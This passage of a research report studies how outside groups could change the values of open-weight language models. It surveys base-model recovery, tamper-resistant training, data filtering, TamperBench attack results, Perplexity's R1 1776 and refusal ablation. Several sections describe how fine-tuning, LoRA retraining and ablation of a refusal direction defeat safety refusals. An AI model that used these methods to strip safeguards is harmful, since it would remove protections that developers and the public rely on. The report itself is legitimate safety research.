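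*It's All Training* (2026) replaces separate pre-training and post-training with a single stage, training a 600-million-parameter model entirely on synthetic text that already includes instructions and answers. Two otherwise identical models trained on web text couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers without post-training, and with it they still trailed the first model by 11 to 17 points. If large developers adopted this method, they would have no base model to publish.

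Ai2 is unusual in releasing checkpoints from earlier in training. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that Ai2 published 267 checkpoints from the training of its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, including many from before midtraining. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), outside researchers started from the end of pretraining and ran midtraining, SFT, DPO and RL themselves with Ai2's published data. A group that distrusts assistant text could do the same with that text removed, though a 1-billion-parameter model is too small for subtle moral questions.

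### Opinions that base models already have

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at several stages of training on 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. They used 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version. The base model's answers already leaned the same way as the finished assistant's, but more weakly. Both leaned, for example, towards more social welfare and environmental protection.

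OLMo's stances on eight policy issues also correlated at about 0.9 with those in its training text. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because stances in the different pretraining collections correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo's answers would probably have matched another model's training text almost as well.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that the base versions of three models, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mostly came out near the American political centre, while the finished versions came out near strong Democrats. But the base models came out there because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and this inconsistency could easily have hidden a weak lean. Taken together, the two studies most likely show that base models have a weak lean, which post-training makes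 stronger and more consistent. OLMo 3's training data fits this explanation, since left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by less than two to one in pretraining and by about six to one in supervised fine-tuning.

Midtraining doesn't seem to be the source of OLMo's political lean. Its midtraining text had 1.66 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, slightly fewer than the 1.77 in its ordinary pretraining text. A society that avoided assistant text would probably still start from a model with a political slant.

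*The Assistant Axis* (2026) may be more troubling for a religious society. It found a direction in the activations of two finished models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to behaving as an assistant. When the researchers pushed the matching base models along this direction, they described themselves as helpful kinds of people, and they mentioned spiritual or religious purposes significantly less often. Ordinary text may therefore link helpfulness with secular speech, and a religious society that trains a base model to be helpful would have to work against that link. Some of the effect could also come from the finished models, since the direction was taken from them.

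A base model can also tend to give way to users. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that contribute most when it agrees with a user's wrong answer. Sixteen of the top twenty in the finished model were also among the top twenty in the base model. The society would have to train its model to stand firm whether it started from the base model or the finished one.

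A base model gives people who want to change its values something to build on. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven base models already distinguished several kinds of moral language internally, and that post-training rearranged those distinctions rather than creating them.

### The attempt to recover a base from gpt-oss

In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of the 20-billion-parameter model that behaves much like a base model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), he reasoned that if the weights still held most of what the model had learned in pretraining, a very small change might restore its earlier way of writing.

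Morris trained a LoRA with about 60 million parameters, or 0.3 per cent of the model's total, on about 20,000 ordinary web documents. This took four days on eight processors, which would cost about $2,300 at three dollars an hour each. The new model continued text instead of responding to it. In an example he posted as jxm in *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with more quiz questions, such as who the president of Peru is. It also stopped reasoning step by step and complied with some requests that the original refuses.

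The experiment showed that a small, fairly cheap change can suppress much of a finished model's assistant behaviour. It couldn't show how close the result was to OpenAI's own base model, because outsiders have never seen that model. Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution (roughly, how likely it was to produce each continuation) "with some error", but not its original weights.

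Even that is hard to check. Any model trained on web documents will write more like them, even if its base did not, and some critics suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss mostly on synthetic text. A better test would be to apply the method to a finished model whose base is public and compare the result with that base. Morris planned to extend the work to Qwen's assistants, some of which have public bases.

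The assistant behaviour also returned in some settings. When Morris wrote a prompt as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes answered like a polite chatbot. In the original chat format it could still reason, though less well. The society wants a model for conversation, the setting where the developer's dispositions are most likely to return. VentureBeat describes tests of refusals and memorised book passages, but none of moral or political opinions, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method removes a developer's values.

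### What a clean start costs

A society that starts from a base model avoids the developer's value training but also loses the skills taught in the same stages, and these can be extensive. According to Nvidia's software catalogue, DeepSeek post-trained V4 by using SFT and RL to train a separate expert for each field, then training a single model to combine their abilities. Anyone who starts from the V4 base has to do without this training or build a substitute, and the cost of a substitute depends on which recipes and tools are public.

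The loss matters more for some purposes than for others. A chatbot that explains church teaching has to hold a conversation and reason about unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't need to write software. A political party that wants an agent to search voting records and draft briefings would need the developer's agent training much more.

Midtraining makes the trade-off less severe. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which adding reasoning examples before post-training led to substantial gains afterwards, especially in mathematics. The assistant-like text that makes a base less clean can therefore also make it easier to turn into a capable assistant. However, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that common measures of base models didn't reliably predict their performance after post-training, so it compared the candidates after giving each the same SFT. The society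 would be wise to do this with two or three small bases before choosing one.

If the developer has published its post-training data, the society could keep most of it and replace the examples that carry values. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of OLMo 3's SFT data, only 2.6 per cent of documents leaned clearly left or right. Their classifier looked for political content, so the society would have to search separately for examples about sexual ethics or prayer. The remaining examples could still pass on the values of whichever assistant wrote them, as mathematics answers did in Liu and colleagues' study. Lucie's developers took this risk when they trained one of their assistants partly on synthetic instructions from ChatGPT.

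The society could also start partway through post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) used checkpoints that the developers of OLMo and Apertus had published after each stage, including SFT. A model taken after SFT can already follow instructions but hasn't yet had preference training. However, OLMo 3's SFT data was its most politically lopsided, so starting there would avoid less of the developer's influence than one might expect.

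*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) explores grafting beliefs from one checkpoint onto another, with concern for animal welfare as one of its test cases. If the grafted beliefs persisted under unusual questions, the society could teach doctrine to a base model and transfer it to the finished assistant, keeping the developer's reasoning training. It would presumably need both checkpoints, and Alibaba doesn't seem to release both for its largest models.

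## Whether tamper-resistant safeguards would also block changes of values

Developers design tamper-resistant safeguards to keep working after someone changes a model's weights or activations. Most people who work on them want to keep weapons knowledge from anyone who downloads the model. The Catholic society has no use for that knowledge, so such a safeguard would harm it only by also making the model's moral outlook harder to change or making the model worse at other tasks.

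Whether tamper-resistant safeguards would also block changes of values depends on which safeguards the developer used. It may have trained the model so that its refusals survive retraining, kept hazardous text out of pretraining so that the model never learned the dangerous material, or tried to make every kind of fine-tuning fail.

### Refusals trained against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but doesn't prepare it for later changes to its weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates tampering with the weights during safety training.

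1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, either refusals or a scrambling of what it has learned about a hazard.
2. It makes a temporary copy and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would, for up to 64 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.
3. It measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that a copy attacked in the same way will come out safer.
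4. It also trains the original on harmless text, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

The developer repeats the simulated attack and the adjustments 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over many such attacks. D_TR is a set of examples about the hazard, and the loss L_TR is low if the attacked copy still behaves safely on them. D_retain is a set of harmless examples, and L_retain is low if the unattacked model handles them as well as before. The developer uses the two λs to set how much each goal counts. When the hazard is knowledge, behaving safely means making predictions close to random guesses. When the safeguard is a refusal, it means still being more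 likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

Tamirisa's team protected versions of Llama 3 8B and attacked each in 24 to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, where guessing would score 25.

| Hazard | Hazard questions, unprotected | Hazard questions, TAR before attack | Hazard questions, TAR after attack (average) | Other subjects, unprotected | Other subjects, TAR before attack |
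|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The same biosecurity attacks brought models with older safeguards back up to between 61 and 66 per cent, so TAR resisted them far better. TAR also lowered the models' scores on other subjects by about 11 points. The developer can choose a milder setting. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5 on other subjects, but attackers brought its biosecurity score back up to 39.9.

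TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After the attacks, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests to the protected model succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. The protected model also scored lower for conversation even before any attack, at 6.3 compared with 8.1.

A developer could also use TAR to harden a model's political outlook against later training, because nothing in the formula is specific to weapons. For refusals, D_TR consists of pairs of answers, one of which the developer prefers, and these pairs could just as well be about abortion or inheritance tax. Tamirisa and colleagues included only hazards and harmful requests in D_TR, so there is no particular reason to expect their version of TAR to make a model resist training on moral theology.

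Tamper-resistant safeguards could cause problems if a developer has trained the model to decline questions that matter to the society. Many assistants avoid taking sides on contested moral issues. If the developer hardened all of the model's refusals together, the society might end up with a model that explains the rules of fasting in detail but still won't say whether euthanasia is wrong. Hardening refusals has worked poorly so far, which suggests that this obstacle would be modest for now. A moral outlook is a disposition, more like a refusal than like knowledge of virology, so deliberately hardening one would probably work poorly too.

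### Ordinary fine-tuning on a protected model

Tamirisa and colleagues checked whether people could still fine-tune a protected model for harmless purposes. They trained two TAR models on economics texts and tested them on school-level economics. The model protected against biological hazards improved from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, and the one protected against chemical hazards from 58.6 to 62.8 per cent. Their scores on tests about the hazards hardly changed.

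This result is encouraging, but it tests knowledge of only one subject. The researchers also didn't report results for an unprotected model trained on the same texts, which might have learned more. TAR had already lowered the models' general ability, so some of the improvement may have been recovery of that lost ability. None of the studies of tamper resistance described here trained a protected model towards a different political or moral outlook, so any answer to the society's question has to be inferred from experiments that tested other things.

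Liu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to move copies of Llama 3.1 8B between Republican and Democratic answers, and Tamirisa's team added tamper-resistant safeguards to a very similar model. The missing experiment would take little compute. It would put that second model through the same political training with and without the safeguards, then compare how far each version moved, how well the new views held on unfamiliar questions, and how much general ability each lost.

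The society could trigger one side effect of TAR by accident. When the safeguard held against an attack, the attacked model also did badly on unrelated subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues warn ordinary users to keep text about the protected hazard out of their training data, because the trained model may otherwise perform poorly. A political party is unlikely to have this problem, but a Catholic library includes documents on gene editing, embryo research and vaccines, which share some vocabulary with the biology papers that define the hazard. A few such passages among thousands of documents would probably do no harm, but nobody seems to have measured how many would. The engineer could test for harm by training one copy of the model with the bioethics documents and one without.

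### Models that never learned the hazard

Filtering the pretraining text works differently, because it leaves little dangerous knowledge for a later modifier to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A program searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". The cruder version of the filter, which needed less computation, removed every document with at least two of the terms, or 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the finer version, a small language model read the suspect documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

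The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia text, the hazardous knowledge did not return. The Wikipedia test checked only the safeguard, not whether the models gained any new behaviour.

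Filtering a model's training data may not block changes of values. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails on propensities, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Their examples of propensities include "aligning with a particular set of principles", which is close to a change of values. They call this speculation, but they have some evidence. When they attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, those models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also reports signs that filtering is better at preventing complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than simple behaviour, such as offensive text.

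O'Brien and colleagues think that a lack of good training data may limit attackers more than a lack of computing power does, since the research dataset and tests the team borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. The society wouldn't have this difficulty either, because the popes' homilies are already public.

Filtering would seriously hinder a change of values if it removed the tradition the new values come from. After O'Brien's team filtered biology out of the training text, a collection of 24,453 biology documents failed to restore the missing knowledge. Longbeard's library of church teaching has a little over 28,000 documents, which might not have been enough to restore Catholic theology if a developer had filtered it out as thoroughly.

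No developer is likely to filter out Catholicism on purpose, but one that tried to filter its training text for manipulation or extremism would have to decide which sermons and party manifestos count. DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering. The risk is greater for a small sect or a radical party than for a large church, because it has fewer documents and a crude filter could remove most of them. Since most developers don't publish their training text, such a group might notice only that it was unusually hard to teach the model its beliefs.

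### Locks against all fine-tuning

A general lock would prevent the society from changing the model's values at all. The model would work normally as downloaded, but any further training would fail or ruin it. In TAR's formula, the developer would replace the hazard examples in D_TR with examples of every kind.

Earlier methods with names that suggest a ban on all retraining had narrower aims. Tamirisa and colleagues describe "self-destructing models", which were meant to resist learning harmful tasks, and SOPHON, a method of "non-fine-tunable learning" for small image models, which was meant to restrict which tasks a model could transfer to. TAR itself acts a little like a lock on retraining when the training data is hazardous, since the attacked model also loses much of its general ability.

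Extending this to all data looks much harder. TAR protected models less reliably against some kinds of training that it hadn't simulated, and a general safeguard would have to withstand training on any subject, with any method and settings. It would also have to leave the model just as capable until someone tries to retrain it. TAR already lowered Llama 3's score by about 11 points when guarding against one hazard at a time.

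Even if a safeguard blocked fine-tuning, the society would still have some options. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard, and found that safeguards built against harmful fine-tuning remained vulnerable to methods that take fewer resources and involve no training. The study measured harmful answers, but prompts and activation steering can also shift a model's values without fine-tuning, though it is unclear how much of a tradition they can convey.

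A developer could also lock a model with controls outside the model itself. Casper and colleagues discuss tying a model to approved hardware, keeping some of its layers on the developer's own server, and releasing it in encrypted form. They consider hardware locks useful only in niche cases at best. Existing encryption schemes can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than needed. They also note that these are not open-weight releases in the usual sense, because nobody outside the developer could run the whole model independently, so for the society such a model would be much like a closed one.

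### How long the safeguards last

Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best methods fail within several hundred training steps. The comparison is a little unfair, because each step can use 16 or 32 examples, so several hundred steps may involve thousands of examples. But Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", the attempt to remove knowledge after a model has acquired it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning.

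After TAR's first release, other researchers found weaknesses that the original evaluation had missed, which shows why outside tests are useful. Tamirisa's team traced one weakness to contaminated training data, cleaned the data and trained new models. They also confirmed that the protection was dependable for 500 fine-tuning steps but varied at 1,000.

The broadest test so far is Hossain, Kowal and colleagues' *TamperBench* (2026), which tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, five of them with added defences. An attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings, so the researchers ran 40 trials for every pairing of model and attack, roughly 7,500 in all. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1. From each set of 40 trials they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score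 on a general test by no more than 10 per cent.

Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. The worst scores for ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, two models of 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.88 and 0.93, so the larger models were not obviously better protected.

The developer's post-training made models harder to tamper with in some families but not in others. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the finished Qwen3 4B scored 0.76 for harmfulness and its base model 0.84, and other sizes of Qwen3 showed a similar pattern. In Llama 3, the finished models were usually slightly more harmful than their bases. Hossain and colleagues attribute this mainly to the finished models giving better answers, since both kinds refused about equally often. So the society can't assume that a base model will be easier to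 change than a finished assistant, or the reverse.

They also ported seven published defences to the same framework and tested them on three models. Four of the defences made almost no difference to Llama 3 8B Instruct or Qwen3 8B. Two others severely damaged the Llama models, and attackers still obtained harmful answers. TAR lowered the average score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not help the other two models. A version of Llama released by TAR's inventors had a somewhat better worst-case result, but it scored only 0.18 on the general test, against 0.45 for the ordinary model, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format.

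These results are about refusals rather than a tradition's values, and they leave out filtering, the more durable safeguard. But they show that the defences available in 2026 don't make a model's weights hard to change, at least for dispositions like refusal, and that the model can keep most of its ability after the change. So one of these defences is unlikely to stop the society by accident.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after two kinds of harmless training. That is well below the 0.85 it reached under malicious attacks, but enough to matter to a group that publishes its model. The society could train its model only on doctrine and still end up with a chatbot more willing to help with a crime than the one it downloaded.

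The defences were more useful against a mild attack, in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. With well-chosen settings, the Booster defence cut Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. An honest society's training data resembles the mild attack far more than the strong one. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether the defence would also impede training on the new doctrine. If it wouldn't, the society might prefer a model with the defence.

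### What developers use

Casper and colleagues looked at the published documents for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, as of October. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training. The documents for six families mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety, mostly in a few sentences or a paragraph, and some of those passages concerned later training rather than pretraining. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, against deliberate retraining.

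Developers may do more than they document, and practice may have changed since. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced hacking ability, though it isn't clear how they reduced it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into pretraining filters but haven't published enough detail for others to judge them. Casper and colleagues report that one test found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective. As far as outsiders can tell, then, the popular models of 2025 had no hardened safeguards against retraining.

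### Whether this could change by 2028

Filtering is the safeguard most likely to spread, because it is inexpensive, leaves general ability roughly intact, and can be added to the next model a developer pretrains. The main doubt is whether it would work as well on larger models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small and well behind others of their size, and Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much heavier filtering. The evidence for its durability also comes mostly from one collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute's praise isn't independent confirmation. But even if every developer filtered out weapons-related data by 2028, this would hardly affect most groups that want to change a model's values.

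Developers cannot yet reliably harden refusals against tampering. Two years after TAR, no method in *TamperBench* withstood the full set of attacks and kept the model useful. The main obstacle is technical rather than financial. TAR's 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps add up to 48,000 fine-tuning steps, which Tamirisa's team ran for an 8-billion-parameter model on eight processors. A company that trains trillion-parameter models could afford something similar at its own scale, though Tamirisa and colleagues expect to need more efficient methods. Casper and colleagues suggest simulating a wider range of attacks or starting the hardening during pretraining, and either might work. A breakthrough by 2028 is possible, but the results so far give little reason to expect one, and a safeguard that blocked changes in general would need a bigger breakthrough.

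Developers would also have to want tamper-resistant safeguards. Most companies that publish weights do so partly because other people will adapt them. Alibaba advertises the number of Qwen's derivatives, and the companies that signed the July letter defended open weights by saying that customers can fit them to their own needs. A bank that can't train an open model on its own documents has little reason to choose it over a closed one. Even a small drop in performance would hurt developers, who compete over a few points on a benchmark, and TAR lowered scores by more than that. Casper and colleagues concede that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models.

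Some developers could still find a lock attractive. A developer whose model had crossed a capability threshold might have to choose between releasing it with a lock and not releasing it at all. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer may be liable under American law if criminals can easily customise its model to cause serious harm, and a lock would be evidence of reasonable care. A company could also make money from a lock by keeping an unlocked copy for itself, letting everyone run the locked model for free, and charging for changes. The society would then pay the developer for training, on the developer's terms.

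Such locks would probably appear first on the largest models, which the society can barely afford to retrain anyway. The society would need only one reasonably good unlocked model of 20 to 70 billion parameters, and a developer that offered one could expect to take customers from developers that didn't. A law requiring locks on every strong model would remove that option, but a legislature could hardly require a technique that doesn't yet work.

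A lock on particular opinions, however, wouldn't need to make the model less useful to business customers. A bank doesn't care whether it can retrain a model's account of Tiananmen Square. The Chinese government might want to prevent such retraining, since it already requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". It could ask developers to train in the answers it wants and also make them hard to change. This is speculation, and the poor results of attempts to protect refusals suggest that protecting opinions would fail today too. If it ever succeeded, the society could teach a Chinese model its moral theology but not correct what the model says about bishops in China.

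## Re-aligning reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model can be hard to re-align even if its developer did nothing to protect it. Liu and colleagues used short fine-tuning runs to move copies of Llama 3.1 8B from one American party's views to the other's, but that is a small chat model from 2024. The strongest open models of 2026 are reasoning models trained with much more reinforcement learning. If the Catholic society trains one of them on questions and answers from a catechism, the model may learn to recite the catechism but become worse at reasoning.

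### What reinforcement learning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on answers supplied by somebody else. It minimises −E[log π(y|x)] over those answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Reinforcement learning (RL) minimises −E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)] over answers the model has written itself. The advantage, A, is positive for an answer that scores better than the model's other answers to the same question and negative for one that scores worse. Each round of RL starts from what the model already writes, so over many rounds the model comes to favour ways of reasoning it already had. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that, in mathematics, RL made some patterns of reasoning more frequent and taught the model to chain several together, but found no new patterns. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the features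 inside trained models, meaning the recurring patterns of activation that carry information. SFT created many new features and erased many old ones, whereas RL made a few restrained changes.

RL also narrows what a model is likely to write. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) gave two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model, several attempts at each problem. Choosing words more randomly made the assistant more likely to solve a problem at least once, but made the reasoning model less likely to.

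RL on mathematics therefore creates little pressure to change the values a model learned earlier. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT sets a model's stances and that the usual preference data hardly changes them afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values. When the researchers built pairs of answers with sharply different values, preference training overrode the earlier stances. The society can probably change a reasoning model's values in the same way, but doing so without affecting the rest of the model is harder.

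### Why outside examples do damage

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained it on each task separately with SFT and with RL, tried dozens of settings, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. The models trained with RL learned the new task and kept nearly all their old ability. Those trained with SFT did equally well on the new task only by losing old ability, and in mathematics even a small improvement came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

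How much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved its answers. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model afterwards, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is zero if both give every answer with the same probability. It grows large if the trained model has almost stopped giving answers that the original often gave. Measured on the new task alone, the divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a much smaller image-recognition experiment it accounted for 96 per cent, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for between 34 and 58 per cent. A LoRA that adds few numbers is therefore not necessarily gentle.

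The image experiment also shows why RL did less damage. A small network was trained to identify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even number counted as a correct label for an even digit. RL let the network keep the correct labels it already tended to give, while SFT trained it on an arbitrary choice of correct labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also did as well as RL. So SFT does little damage if the examples resemble what the model would already have written.

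Suppose that when people ask a model whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, seven in ten of its answers argue from consequences and three in ten from duty. Rewarding the arguments from duty changes the balance between two kinds of answer the model already gives. Training the model to imitate a 1910 manual of moral theology also teaches it to argue from duty, but it also teaches the manual's vocabulary, long sentences and way of stating conclusions without giving the reasoning. All of these changes add to the model's divergence from the original, though the society wants only the arguments from duty.

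These experiments used small models and tasks with right answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether their rule holds for the largest models. Training on a model's own answers also can't reward an answer the model never gives. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a version of Qwen3 8B that had first been given suitable examples produced the target text 42.8 per cent of the time before RL began. Two other versions never produced it at the start, so they never learned it. If a model never argues from natural law, the society will have to prompt it with the tradition's texts or give it some examples before rewards can help.

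### The chain of thought has to change too

Training a reasoning model on new answers without new reasoning may teach it to stop reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models of 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples that each model saw five times. One set of examples had the same short thought before every refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. The table gives the results for one model, s1.1, in per cent.

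| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| The chat model that s1.1 came from | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 after training on short thoughts | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 after training on long chains of thought | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on the short thoughts was meant to make s1.1 refuse harmful requests, but it also made s1.1 worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 91.6 to 48.8. Training on the long chains reduced its reasoning ability much less, but also removed far fewer of the harmful answers.

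A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on a hard science test after training on SafeChain, while the other two models lost 7 and 8. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they were close to what the tested model would have written itself. This explanation agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' result. However, the DeepSeek model's harmful answers fell by only about 9 points, compared with 30 for s1.1, so it may have kept its science score partly because the training changed it less.

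This study is weaker evidence about RL than it first appears, because the three models had learned to reason mainly by imitating worked examples rather than through RL. It is also limited to refusals. But a society that attached a few stock sentences of reasoning to each catechism answer would repeat the flaw in the short-thought dataset, and could expect a similar loss.

Researchers have since tried to avoid this loss, which they call the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance caused by safety training, or zero if there is no drop. Its method starts with SFT on reasoning about safety, then uses RL with rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. An earlier survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness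 in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that such methods reduce the loss but don't quite remove it.

Reasoning by itself can also change a model's values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that turning on the chain of thought shifted every tested model's expressed values towards order, achievement and tradition. In surveys of this kind, "tradition" means a general respect for custom rather than any particular church's teaching, so this shift may not bring a model closer to Catholic teaching. The society would need to test its model with reasoning turned on, since its members will use it that way.

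### What happened with R1 1776

The best-known attempt to re-align a large reasoning model is R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship DeepSeek had trained into it. The model came out on 18 February 2025 and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*. eWeek reports that when someone asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and offered no forecast, while R1 1776 discussed possible export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

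Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained DeepSeek R1 with 40,000 prompts in several languages. It didn't disclose where the new answers and chains of thought came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and also found that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

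Independent researchers confirmed part of this. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but other models treated as harmless. R1 1776 censored none of them. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers also compared R1 1776's answers with answers they had managed to get from the original R1. Two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the original more accurate in 58 and 62.5 per cent of cases respectively. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08, but GPT-4.1 judged both claims false.

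I would not lean too heavily on those percentages.

The judges were language models that had to pick one answer each time, and the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with their own method. Still, the result suggests that training can make a model willing to discuss a subject without making its answers accurate.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that compression brought some of the censorship back. In its tests, an 8-bit copy of the smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was running the compressed one in its service, and it fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh's team also used Perplexity's service and found no censorship, perhaps because it tested after the fix.

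R1 1776 is good evidence that an outside company can change how a very large reasoning model handles a few hundred topics without obvious damage to its reasoning. The Catholic society has a harder task because it wants answers that few models give by default, whereas Perplexity wanted R1 to say what most other models already say about China.

### What removing refusals leaves in place

Refusal ablation, a popular technique, changes little in a model besides its refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that refusal depended on one direction in the activations of each chat model studied. Removing that direction made the models stop refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. After the removal, most standard test scores changed little, though scores for truthfulness fell.

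Later research found that refusal is more complex. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined eleven kinds of refusal and found that they had distinct directions and that some components of refusal remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026) describes work that separated a model's judgement that a request is harmful from its act of refusing. A model can therefore still judge a request to be harmful while complying with it. Ablation suppresses the refusal without changing that judgement, so it doesn't give the model new values.

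The limits of ablation are clearer in reasoning models. Of the R1 replies that Naseh and colleagues classed as censored, 2.7 per cent were outright refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China, which ablation would presumably not change. A reasoning model's chain of thought can also lead it to refuse. Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but in one case its chain of thought listed the main events of the 1989 protests and then concluded that the subject was too sensitive to summarise.

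Arditi and colleagues tested ablation before reasoning models became common. They found that it reduced performance only slightly, but the loss may be larger in a long chain of thought, where one early mistake can ruin every later step. Huang and colleagues' results also show that a model can come to refuse far less often without any ablation. Reasoning training alone raised s1.1's rate of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent, though nobody had tried to change the model's values.

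### Giving a reasoning model a new character

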